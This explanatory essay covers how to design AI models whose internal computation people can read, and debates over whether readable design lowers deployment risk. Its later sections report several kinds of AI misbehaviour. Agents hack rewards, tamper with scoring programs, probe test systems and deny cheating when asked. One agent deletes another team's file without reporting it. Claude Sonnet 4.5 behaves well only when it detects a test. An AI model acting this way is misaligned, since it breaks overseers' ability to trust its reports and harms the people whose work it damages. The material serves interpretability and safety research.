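# Designing AI systems whose internal computation people can understand

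## Why the process inside a trained model has to be discovered

Interpretability is the effort to explain, in terms a person can follow, how an AI model's internal computation produces its outputs. Most researchers in the field study existing models. A smaller number try to build models whose computation people can read from the start, hoping that developers could then check how a model works before releasing it.

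A programmer who writes a tax calculator chooses every step of the calculation, whereas the developers of a language model choose a goal and a training procedure, and training produces the steps. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Developers know the specified goal because they set it, through instructions, a written specification, training data or a reward. But they have to discover the process, which is the computation the trained model carries out to produce its outputs.

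### What training settles and what it leaves open

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Training a language model starts from random weights and a great deal of text. At each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is a number that measures how badly it did: the lower the probability it gave to the token that really came next, the higher the loss. A procedure called gradient descent then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way:

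new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

Repeating this over enormous numbers of examples produces what developers call a base model. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists further stages that follow: training to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences, training to shape the model's character, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding tasks with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning, the number to improve is a reward, and the updates make highly rewarded outputs more likely. In their ordinary form, both the loss and the reward score the model's output and include no term for the steps that produce it.

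Even a network with only two weights can produce the same outputs from different internal values. Suppose it multiplies its input x by a to get an internal value, then multiplies that value by b to get the output. If the correct output is 6x, the weights a = 2, b = 3 fit the training data perfectly, and so do a = 1, b = 6 and every other pair whose product is 6. For an input of 1, the internal value is 2 in the first network and 1 in the second, and other pairs can make it any nonzero number. The networks also differ in their sensitivity to noise, since adding 0.1 to the internal value raises the output by 0.3 in the first and by 0.6 in the second. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) analyses the general case, in which matrices replace the two weights, and also finds that networks with identical input–output behaviour can differ in their internal representations and sensitivity to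 noise.

Those networks agree on every input, but larger ones may not. Levine cites a proof that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n data points in d dimensions, including random labels. A large network therefore has a vast number of weight settings that fit its training data but give different answers on other inputs. This disagreement appears even on ordinary test data. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compares 20 pairs of networks that had different training histories but shared a final stretch of 10,000 updates. Average accuracy was 98.60% for one group and 98.48% for the other, yet the paired networks gave different answers on 2.74% of examples, and their internal representations remained measurably different.

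A gap of a few per cent can be far wider on unfamiliar inputs, and test scores don't reveal this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image classifiers that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. On holiday snapshots, a classifier that looks for fingers scores nearly the same as one that looks for fish, so a test set drawn from those snapshots can't distinguish them, though their scores would differ on underwater photographs.

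Sometimes a model's process is sound but nothing like what a person would guess. The standard example is a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. A person would add 9 and 5, then subtract 12. The network had learned to represent numbers as waves and add them with trigonometry (a Fourier method), which researchers worked out only afterwards. Developers also can't count on such a discovery to apply to the next model. Barez and colleagues find fair support for the view that separately trained models arrive at similar patterns of computation. The evidence that their internal representations also converge is weaker and depends on fragile similarity measures.

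Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and safety teams rely on reading it. But that text is itself an output of the process inside the model, and Levine notes that newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing anything down.

### The parts of a transformer

Looking for the process means examining the model's parts, the most basic of which is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero (ReLU). The result is the neuron's activation. Weights are fixed once training ends, while activations change with the input. A layer is a set of neurons that operate in parallel.

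Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a list of numbers and carries that list through its layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this list, called the residual stream, as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back, while the stream itself does no processing.

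stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + neuron output

Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes which earlier tokens to copy from and, separately, what to copy. Neurons, which are grouped into blocks called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), transform the information at each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the last token into a score for every possible next token.

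OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) has an example small enough to follow from end to end. In the programming language Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. In one of OpenAI's models the work goes like this:

1. At the opening mark, one position in the residual stream registers single quotes and another registers double quotes.
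2. Two neurons in the first layer combine these into two new quantities: "there is a quotation mark here", and "it is single rather than double".
3. Ten layers on, an attention head uses the first quantity to locate the opening mark, passing over everything in between, and copies the second quantity to the end of the string.
4. The final step turns the copied quantity into a high score for the matching mark.

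This is a circuit, a set of internal parts and connections that together carry out one behaviour. The researchers checked it by ablation, which means switching off or replacing an internal part to see how the output changes. The circuit still did the task when they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. The example also contains concepts. From here on, a concept means an internal quantity of the model paired with a human description of what it stands for, such as "single rather than double". Much of the literature calls the internal quantity a feature. The pairing is a hypothesis that can be wrong. Barez and colleagues add that some quantities that matter to a model's computation may have no natural human description.

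To get tidy circuits like the quotation-mark one, OpenAI trained a sparse model, in which nearly all the connection weights are zero. In an ordinary, dense model, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to take part in several unrelated tasks.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Their leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. Space in a transformer is tight. Elhage and colleagues estimate that in the first half of a 50-layer transformer, about a hundred neurons write into the residual stream for every dimension it has.

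*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a network that has two neurons and must keep track of three concepts: red, green and blue. If each neuron stands for one colour, no neuron is left for the third. The network can instead give each colour a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart. Red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), where the first number is the activation of neuron 1 and the second that of neuron 2. When several colours are present, their contributions add up. Reading a colour back means multiplying the two activations by that colour's own two numbers, adding the products, and setting any negative result to zero.

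| Colours present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Red, green, blue as read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red at full strength | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Green at full strength | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Red and green, both full | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Red at one third | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33, 0, 0 |
| Red full, green and blue at two thirds | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33, 0, 0 |
| All three, full | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one colour present, the scheme works perfectly. With two, the readings are too weak but still identify the right colours. With three, it fails, because a dark red and a pale salmon produce exactly the same activations and white produces none. The scheme is therefore useful only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Most concepts in text are sparse. For example, very few sentences involve both Byzantine coinage and knitting.

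Someone who inspects the neurons without knowing the scheme would see that neuron 1 goes up for red and down for both green and blue, while neuron 2 goes up for green, down for blue, and doesn't change for red. Neither neuron matches a concept that has a name. The network represents each color as a direction across the two neurons, and nothing in the weights labels those directions.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial concepts into fewer dimensions than there were concepts, then reconstruct the list. When the concepts were present most of the time, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important of five and dropped the rest. As the concepts became sparser, it represented more of them, despite the interference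 between them. Five equally important concepts formed a regular pentagon; for three, the best arrangement is the triangle of the colour example. Networks used superposition only if they had the function that sets negative readings to zero, which removes much of the interference.

The scheme has far more room in real models, which have thousands of dimensions. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, and so hardly interfere, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the rest of the network must also be able to read the stored concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, reports that reading them with a single linear step requires a width nearly quadratic in the number of concepts present at once. More elaborate decoding can work with a width that grows only in proportion to that number.

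It is still unclear how far this describes large language models. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis in these models, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for every concept. Either way, people cannot identify a dense model's concepts just by listing its neurons.

### Explaining afterwards or building it in

There are two ways to respond. After-the-fact interpretability takes a model that was trained without any requirement to be readable and tries to explain it. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations out of a long list of candidate concepts, using only a few at a time. The candidates are often much easier to name than neurons are. But the rebuilt activations are a copy, and the copy is imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues report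 what happened when researchers put one, with 16 million candidate concepts, in place of the corresponding activations inside GPT-4: its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The shortfall is an example of a residual, the part of a prediction that the explanation does not account for. (It has nothing to do with the residual stream.)

The other response is to build or train the model so that people can read some stated part of its process directly. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two responses with a causal test. For a model to count as understandable by design, its readable parts must lie on the path that produces the output, so that changing them changes the output.

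An understandable design needs parts that people can interpret and that the model uses to compute its output. People can't interpret the neurons in a dense model, even though the model computes with them. A sparse autoencoder provides concepts that people can interpret, but the original model runs without the autoencoder, so those concepts are not part of its computation. Researchers can still learn a good deal by shifting the model's activations in a direction the autoencoder has identified and observing how the output changes, but they can't assume that the named concepts capture everything the model uses.

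Some designs meet the test only in part. They pass most of the work through readable concepts and the rest through a side channel that no one can read, because performance suffers without it. Gao and colleagues count these as built-in interpretability with partial fidelity. Calling a model "understandable by design" is therefore of little use without saying which part is understandable. Sharkey and colleagues note that many attempts to force activations to be readable produced models that performed worse than ordinary ones and still let superposition "sneak through". Even so, they think that training for performance alone and interpreting the model afterwards may be the wrong approach for anyone who wants both performance and interpretability.

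Decision trees and simple linear formulas have always been open to inspection, but for a long time they were too weak for tasks such as language. The more ambitious idea, that understanding could guide the design of powerful neural networks, owes much to Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019. Evan Hubinger (2019) described Olah's thinking in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long conversations with him, and warned that the account was Hubinger's own interpretation. In this account, machine learning researchers made progress by trying many techniques against benchmarks and keeping whatever scored well. Olah hoped for "deliberate design", in which researchers improve a model because they understand why it works, and he expected this change to improve safety. He compared the existing practice to building bridges by piling up wood. People who have only seen bridges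 built that way may not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger one, but once they have watched someone analyse a bridge's structure, they notice when the analysis is missing.

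## Deciding whether understandable design lowers deployment risk

If understanding helps researchers build better models, as Olah hoped, it will also help them build more powerful ones. The case for understandable design is that such a model could be safer to deploy even so. It has three premises:

1. People can understand capable models well enough to recognise serious flaws in them.
2. Developers use this understanding to fix dangerous flaws before deployment that they would otherwise have missed.
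3. The safety gained outweighs the danger that any added capability brings.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. For instance, a company might understand its model well enough to find a flaw, but release the model anyway because a competitor was about to launch.

Olah put the most weight on catching flaws before deployment. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* calls this a mulligan, a golfer's free second shot. Developers inspect the trained model and, if it has learned a dangerous stand-in for the specified goal, throw it away and try again. Hubinger limits the benefit to models that aren't actively trying to deceive the inspection tools.

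Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that testing a model's behaviour is not enough to assess its risks. Questioning a model suspected of deceit is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but they aren't reliable. Amodei wants a "brain scan" that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, among many other problems. Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

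### Safety and speed together

Olah accepted that interpretability would probably speed up AI development, and saw a downside in that. In 2019, interpretability's main competitor was automated trial and error, such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network layouts and keeps the ones that score best. If researchers who understand their models can beat such programs, AI advances faster, but the field also shifts to deliberate design, which Olah expected to help safety a great deal. If they can't, neither happens, though interpretability remains useful for auditing. Olah was willing to bet that the safety benefit outweighs the downside of faster progress, but the fact that the two occur together doesn't show that it does.

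Some of the expected benefit is a change in engineering norms, which is the point of Olah's comparison with bridges. Once a few developers can explain parts of their models, customers and regulators can reasonably ask other developers why they can't. That pressure could improve models that weren't designed to be understandable.

In the online discussion of *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Hubinger also argued that interpretability research opens up paths to artificial general intelligence (AGI) that make alignment easier. AGI means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people, and aligning it means getting it to do what people want. The paths that interpretability research opens up may turn out to be shorter too, but Hubinger doesn't count that against them. If developers are going to take the fastest path regardless of safety, making that path safer is a gain.

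The argument is weaker if understandable models take longer to build, because developers in a hurry won't build them. That seems to be the case now. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported some progress on inherently interpretable models, but no signs that the techniques would become cheap enough for frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. A design too expensive for those models won't accelerate AI much or protect many users.

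### A calculation with invented numbers

The trade-off is easier to examine with numbers. All the figures below are invented.

| | Opaque model | Readable, stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that training produces a dangerous flaw | 10% | 12% |
| Chance that developers catch and fix it | 30% | 60% |
| Chance that a flawed model reaches users | 7% | 4.8% |

The last row is the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of missing it: 10% × 0.7 = 7% and 12% × 0.4 = 4.8%. The stronger model is more likely to have a flaw but less likely to reach users with one. To compare the risks, the harm has to come in as well:

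expected harm = chance of a flaw × chance of missing it × harm if the flawed model is released

The readable model is less risky than the opaque one if their failures do equal harm, but riskier if its failures do more than about 1.46 times as much (7 ÷ 4.8). A stronger model could easily exceed that ratio, because people would trust it with more important work. Faster progress can also cancel the gain. If it meant three releases in the time that two would have taken, the number of releases would rise by a factor of 1.5, which is more than 1.46.

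The catch rate matters as much. Charbel-Raphaël (2023) warns in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that interpretability can give people a false sense of control. Suppose the developers of the readable model feel so confident that they cut back on other tests, and their catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. The chance of releasing a flawed model is then 7.2%, slightly higher than for the opaque one.

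Flaws that ordinary tests would have found anyway also don't count as a benefit of interpretability. If those tests catch 30% of the flaws in either model, reading the stronger model's process must catch about 43% of the remaining flaws to bring the total to 60%. The remaining flaws are likely to be harder to find.

### Whether a little understanding is worse than none

The sharpest challenge in the 2019 discussion came from a commenter, Raemon, who suggested that partial understanding might be more dangerous than none. This would be so if opaque methods could never produce general intelligence, but moderately well-understood designs could produce it without being reliable enough to align. Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, and that opaque methods were already proving powerful. Later events favour Hubinger. Developers did not have to understand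 their models to make them highly capable, and by 2025 Amodei was describing a race in which interpretability was behind.

A milder version of the worry is that understanding might still lead developers to build dangerous systems sooner. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, responded in the same discussion that engineers in nearly every field make useful things by learning how the parts work and combining them deliberately. Understanding AI better therefore has the direct effect of making people more likely to build systems that do what they want. The argument that it does harm assumes that there is a stage at which systems are capable but unsafe, that the field hasn't reached it yet, and that understanding will bring the field to that stage but not past it. Shah gives less weight to indirect effects the more such assumptions they need. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, though it doesn't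 show that there is no such stage. Shah also acknowledged that this view of engineering would be a poor guide if AI capabilities jumped suddenly.

Better theory could also speed up trial and error. If researchers explain why today's best models work, experimenters could use the explanation to rule out thousands of unpromising architectures and training settings, search the rest more quickly, and soon build a stronger model that no one understands. The explanation would still cover only the old model. Understandable design partly addresses this problem, because a developer who insists on readability has to make the new model readable too. But competitors can use the same explanation without requiring their own models to be readable.

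How serious this is depends on what researchers learn. Steven Byrnes, another participant, distinguished understanding a particular trained model's weights and activations from understanding why an architecture or learning algorithm works well. Byrnes thought the first kind of knowledge was great for safety, while the second mostly added capability and would accumulate anyway. Olah replied that many people expect the first to lead to the second. An ordinary experiment gives researchers only one or two bits of information, whether the loss went up or down, and looking inside the model could give them far more. For example, Olah's team had found that the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature in an image classifier called InceptionV1 all form in one place, which suggested adding neurons there. But someone else got much better results by adding layers at random and trying a dozen other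 changes.

Olah concluded that the existing approach was very hard to beat, and expected interpretability to improve safety substantially before it sped up AI at all. Olah would have been more cautious if interpretability had already seemed to be speeding up AI. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists improvements that have come from studying how networks work, including a leading image classifier as early as 2013 and, more recently, better ways of representing word order, which helped language models handle very long texts. Potts had no clear success story for safety. In April 2025, for example, an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering, and as far as the public knows, OpenAI found and fixed the problem without analysing any circuits. By this account the capability gains came first, the reverse of what Olah expected, although Potts counts a good deal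 of informal analysis as interpretability.

A better candidate for a safety success came later that year, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it detected one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. This is good evidence that looking inside a model can expose a problem that behavioural tests miss.

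The Sonnet 4.5 result is weaker evidence for understandable design, because the model was not built to be readable, the researchers understood it very incompletely, and they found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts. A readable model should therefore be compared with an ordinary model that developers have examined with the best after-the-fact tools. In the invented example, tools that raised the opaque model's catch rate from 30% to 52% would lower its risk to 4.8%, the same as the readable model's.

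### Systems that may be too complex to explain

All of this assumes that people can understand capable models, which Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which consist of huge numbers of parts with many weak interactions. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracing molecules. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory takes perhaps a kilobyte. If so short an explanation were adequate, a much smaller model could presumably have performed the same task. Compressing a model into a short explanation also tends to discard rare cases, which include many of the dangerous ones.

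Skeptics also point to the poor track record of methods for interpreting models. In one test, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. A Google DeepMind team spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, did one task, and the parts they identified did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

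Dmitry Vaintrob's *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies to the general form of this objection. An engineer can check that a bridge is stable without modelling the crystal structure of its steel, because the small scale affects the large one only through a few well-understood quantities, such as heat and strain. If neural networks also separate into scales, deception belongs to the large scale, and checking for it might mean tracking a few high-level behaviours at each token. Vaintrob considers this story plausible but gives it less than even odds. That is enough to rebut the claim that interpretability can't work, but it could hardly justify releasing a model. Vaintrob also thinks that very strange and advanced AI will probably arrive before even rough methods of tracking deception from the inside.

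The two sides disagree less than a reader would expect from their titles. Hendrycks and Hiscott object mainly to building up an explanation from individual neurons and circuits. They recommend studying patterns across many neurons, which also means looking for structure at a larger scale.

Few researchers expect an explanation of a model to fit in a paragraph. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Charbel-Raphaël's essay, suggested that a successful explanation might be a thousandth of the size of the model. For a model with a trillion weights, that would be at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. No one could read it all, but people could look up the pages relevant to a question.

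A comment on Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) points out that someone who looks up an answer inside a model can be certain of it only if they also know that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. In a dense model, almost any other part might invalidate it. A design that limits which parts can influence which outputs would leave less to rule out, which is one of the better reasons to design models to be readable.

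Optimists also point to how easy neural networks are to experiment on. Potts notes that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists persevere with far less convenient material. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) adds that researchers can measure every activation and repeat any experiment as often as they like. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it is right about access. This access lets researchers test an explanation, though the explanation may still be long.

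Olah expected stronger models to be easier to interpret, up to a point, because weak networks lack the capacity for clear concepts and rely on muddled ones. InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker classifier. Beyond human-level performance, Olah thought, the concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post describing these views a year later, found the evidence thin. Even when a model uses concepts that are simple for people, those concepts can be hard to find inside it. People easily understand human concepts, for example, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring.

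### Safety by design without looking inside

Charbel-Raphaël would rather avoid building powerful, dangerous AI than build it and then have to align it. The essay calls for AI that is "safe, by design", and argues that coordination between developers and a stronger safety culture would do more to achieve this than interpretability would. It also argues that almost anything people want to do with interpretability is easier to do without it.

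The essay also argues that inspection may not reveal that a model is dangerous. Finding a concept that responds to guns doesn't show whether the model uses guns or only recognises them. A model that would seize power if it had the chance may not be planning to when developers inspect it, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plans for what to do in a jungle. Even something perfectly understood can be dangerous, as nuclear weapons are.

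Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that understanding what goes on inside neural networks is precisely how one gets safety by design. That is too strong as a general rule, because developers can also make a system safer by limiting what it can access, whatever happens inside it. But the essay's own technical proposals rely on understanding. One is to keep models reasoning in plain English. Another, under the heading "explainability by design", is to replace a large model with several weaker ones that exchange messages people can read. The disagreement is partly about whether the readable steps should be in the text that passes between models or in the computation within them.

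Shah replied that two arguments for calling interpretability dangerous in itself apply to any technique for building aligned models. The arguments are that interpretability also helps capabilities and that training against an interpretability tool can teach a model to fool it.

Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed the essay and withdrew part of it. The claim that interpretability research is too dangerous to publish now seemed mostly wrong, because the field had not boosted capabilities much. Calling the detection of deception "out of reach" also seemed a little too strong, and sparse autoencoders had worked better than expected. But Charbel-Raphaël still couldn't name a reverse-engineering technique that beat simpler methods on a realistic task, apart from tasks whose aim was interpretability itself, and still thought coordination mattered more.

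Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues that understanding is useful even where simpler methods currently work better, because developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working. When people fix software by changing settings until it works, the fix tends to fail without warning when something else changes. Safety methods could fail in the same way, since future models will probably differ a great deal from present ones.

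Potts similarly recommends that someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risk should rely mainly on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave, and should also invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

### Searching for a system or designing one

Alex Flint's *Search versus design* (2020) gives the fullest argument that readable construction can earn a kind of trust that testing can't. In search, which includes machine learning, engineers state an objective, let a procedure try an enormous number of candidates, and keep whichever scores best. In design, they build with parts whose properties they know, and they regularly stop to reorganise the result into pieces they can describe briefly. Flint calls the building construction and the reorganising factorization, and search involves only construction.

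Suppose someone trains a network to sort lists of whole numbers, and it passes every test. Sorting is simple to test, since the right answer is always known and test cases are easy to generate. Flint would still not use the network where a single mistake could kill people, because any set of tests has a longest list and a largest number, and can't show what happens beyond them. Before trusting the network, Flint would want to take it apart, work out what each piece does, and check that together the pieces sort correctly. Similarly, aviation regulators review both test flights and the manufacturer's description of how each subsystem works before they approve an aircraft.

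Flint calls such a description a "helpful story" if it is both simple and accurate. "Put in a picture and it tells you whether it shows a cat or a dog" is a simple and fairly accurate story about a classifier, and people can use the classifier on that basis, but it doesn't explain how the classifier works. Explaining how a system works also requires stories about its parts, and about the parts of those parts, with only a little unexplained "glue" at each level, a standard that a car meets but a tree doesn't.

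Very few of the systems that can do a given job have a simple story that explains how they work. Designers can consider only those systems, whereas someone who explains a system afterwards has to work with whatever the search produced. Training a system so that its outputs fit a simple story isn't enough either. Flint discusses medical networks that Wu and colleagues trained so that small decision trees could imitate their outputs. On one task, the tree and the network agreed in about 85–90% of cases. The tree didn't explain the network's output in the remaining cases, and it didn't describe the network's internal steps in any of them.

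Flint admits that design has a serious weakness. It moves at the speed of human thought, while search improves with every increase in computing power. In 2020 nobody knew how to design a program that tells cats from dogs, though search could produce one easily. Flint therefore proposed automating design, so that computers would produce systems and their stories together. Flint didn't know how to do this and found factorization the most mysterious part. One suggestion was to start from existing machine learning and modify it. Most work on understandable neural networks does this, keeping the search but restricting it to candidates with some readable structure.

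The restriction does little harm only if good models remain to choose from. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whose work Flint reviews, argues that they usually do, because many models fit the same data almost equally well and at least one of them is likely to be readable. Rudin's group has found such models for tasks such as predicting whether a person will be arrested again within two years. These models are short lists of rules. Readable models are harder to build for images. In the image classifiers Rudin proposes, people can see which parts of earlier pictures the model matched to the new one, but they still can't understand the first layers, which turn pixels into features the model can match.

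## Stating what must be understood to connect a goal to a process

Restricting the search to readable models helps only if developers know what they need to read in them. In one safety test, an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer to carry out tasks) had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams of programmers share. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

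To say what went wrong, one has to keep four things apart:

- **What people want:** more free space, with nobody's work damaged.
- **The specified goal:** the instruction to free up space, along with any check that decides whether the task is done.
- **The process:** the computation that led the model to choose that file.
- **The behaviour:** the deletion, and the missing report.

Developers can see the goal they wrote and the behaviour that resulted, but several processes could have led from one to the other. The model may have picked the largest file without computing anything about who was using it, or it may have registered that the file was in use and deleted it anyway. If the screen already showed that the file was in use, the record of the agent's actions would be the same in both cases. The second process is far more worrying and would need a different remedy.

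*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar division for people who use AI systems. The user and the system have to agree on what to do, how to do it, and whether the output is what the user wanted. The paper calls the gap between what a user intends and how the system goes about it the Process Gulf. Its example is an image generator that starts from random noise, which is nothing like the way a person makes a picture. The paper is about a user with one task to finish, but a developer deciding whether to release a model faces the same gulf for every task that anyone might give it.

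### Wrong goals and wrong processes

A model can fail people because its developers specified the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misspecification, and it is hard to avoid because what people want is hard to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) points out that developers train on user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passed tests for working code. A model can also fail when the goal is right, because training produced a process that fits the goal only on the training examples. This is called goal misgeneralization. A single model can have both problems (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025).

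The best-known case of misgeneralization comes from a simple video game called CoinRun. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else scores. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level.

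The reward was correct on every level the agent played, so no one checking the scores would have found a mistake. But running right always led to the coin in the training levels, so the goal was badly specified if the specification includes those levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This didn't require interpretability, but someone had to suspect that the coin's position mattered.

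It is hard to predict which stand-in a model will learn. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The training had left open whether the goal was defined by colour or shape, and the agent learned to follow colour.

Even afterwards, behaviour doesn't reliably show what a model has learned. An agent that heads for the right-hand wall looks just like one that heads right, and researchers needed further experiments to favour the second description. The part of the CoinRun network that estimated how well the game was going had also learned a different stand-in for the goal from the part that chose the moves. The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. So "it runs right" is a short and mostly accurate account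 of the process, but an incomplete one.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports the same kind of failure in other settings. One agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, although it could observe its score falling and would have scored better by standing still. The researchers also gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten examples of arithmetic problems in which it had to ask the user for two unknown values. When it was then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked what 6 was.

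Shah and colleagues define a model as having a goal in some setting if it performs the corresponding task well there, whether or not it represents the goal internally. This behavioural definition lets researchers test for misgeneralization, but they can't tell from a positive result which internal parts to change.

### Cheating by current agents

CoinRun is an old and very small example. The most similar behavior in today's models is reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests of leading models. For 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.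 One of the scenarios is the build-cache deletion, and others involve tampering with the scoring program.

The individual figures are rough. Faisal reports a measured rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But uncertainty of that size is too small to explain the difference between the best and worst models.

Clearer goals can greatly reduce cheating without eliminating it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks, with and without instructions against cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Yet eight models still passed tasks by cheating under those instructions, and four cheated more when told not to. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the system that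 ran the test.

Those remaining cases look like a wrong process, since the models did what the instructions plainly ruled out. But a language model gets one goal from its instructions and another from its training reward. If the reward counted any passed test as a success, then training rewarded cheating, and the fault lies partly in a goal that the developers set months earlier.

The rates also depend heavily on circumstances. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Developers therefore learn little from a low benchmark rate about how a model will behave in a team, unless they also know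 what the cheating depends on.

Cheating is also hard to count. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the tests, used an automated monitor to look for actions outside the permitted scope. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some of these actions.

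### What reading the process can settle

If developers could read the CoinRun agent's process, they would see that its steering depended very little on the coin. They would know at once that this was wrong, because they had asked the agent to get the coin. Reading the process addresses this kind of failure directly.

Understanding the process helps much less when the goal is badly specified. Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for high user ratings, and an inspection shows that its answers depend strongly on a concept best described as "what this user would like to hear". The process serves the specified goal very well, but ratings were never what the company really wanted, so the remedy is to change the goal. Inspecting the process may help someone notice the problem, since the concept makes it unusually plain, but it won't show them what the new goal should be.

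For the failures that reading does address, looking inside is only part of what developers need. The coin agent shows what else is required:

1. **A description of acceptable processes.** The agent's outputs were right on every training level, so a list of right outputs would not have excluded it. "The steering must depend on where the coin is" would have.
2. **An explanation that covers enough of the computation.** An account of how the agent jumps over obstacles could be entirely correct and never touch on the coin.
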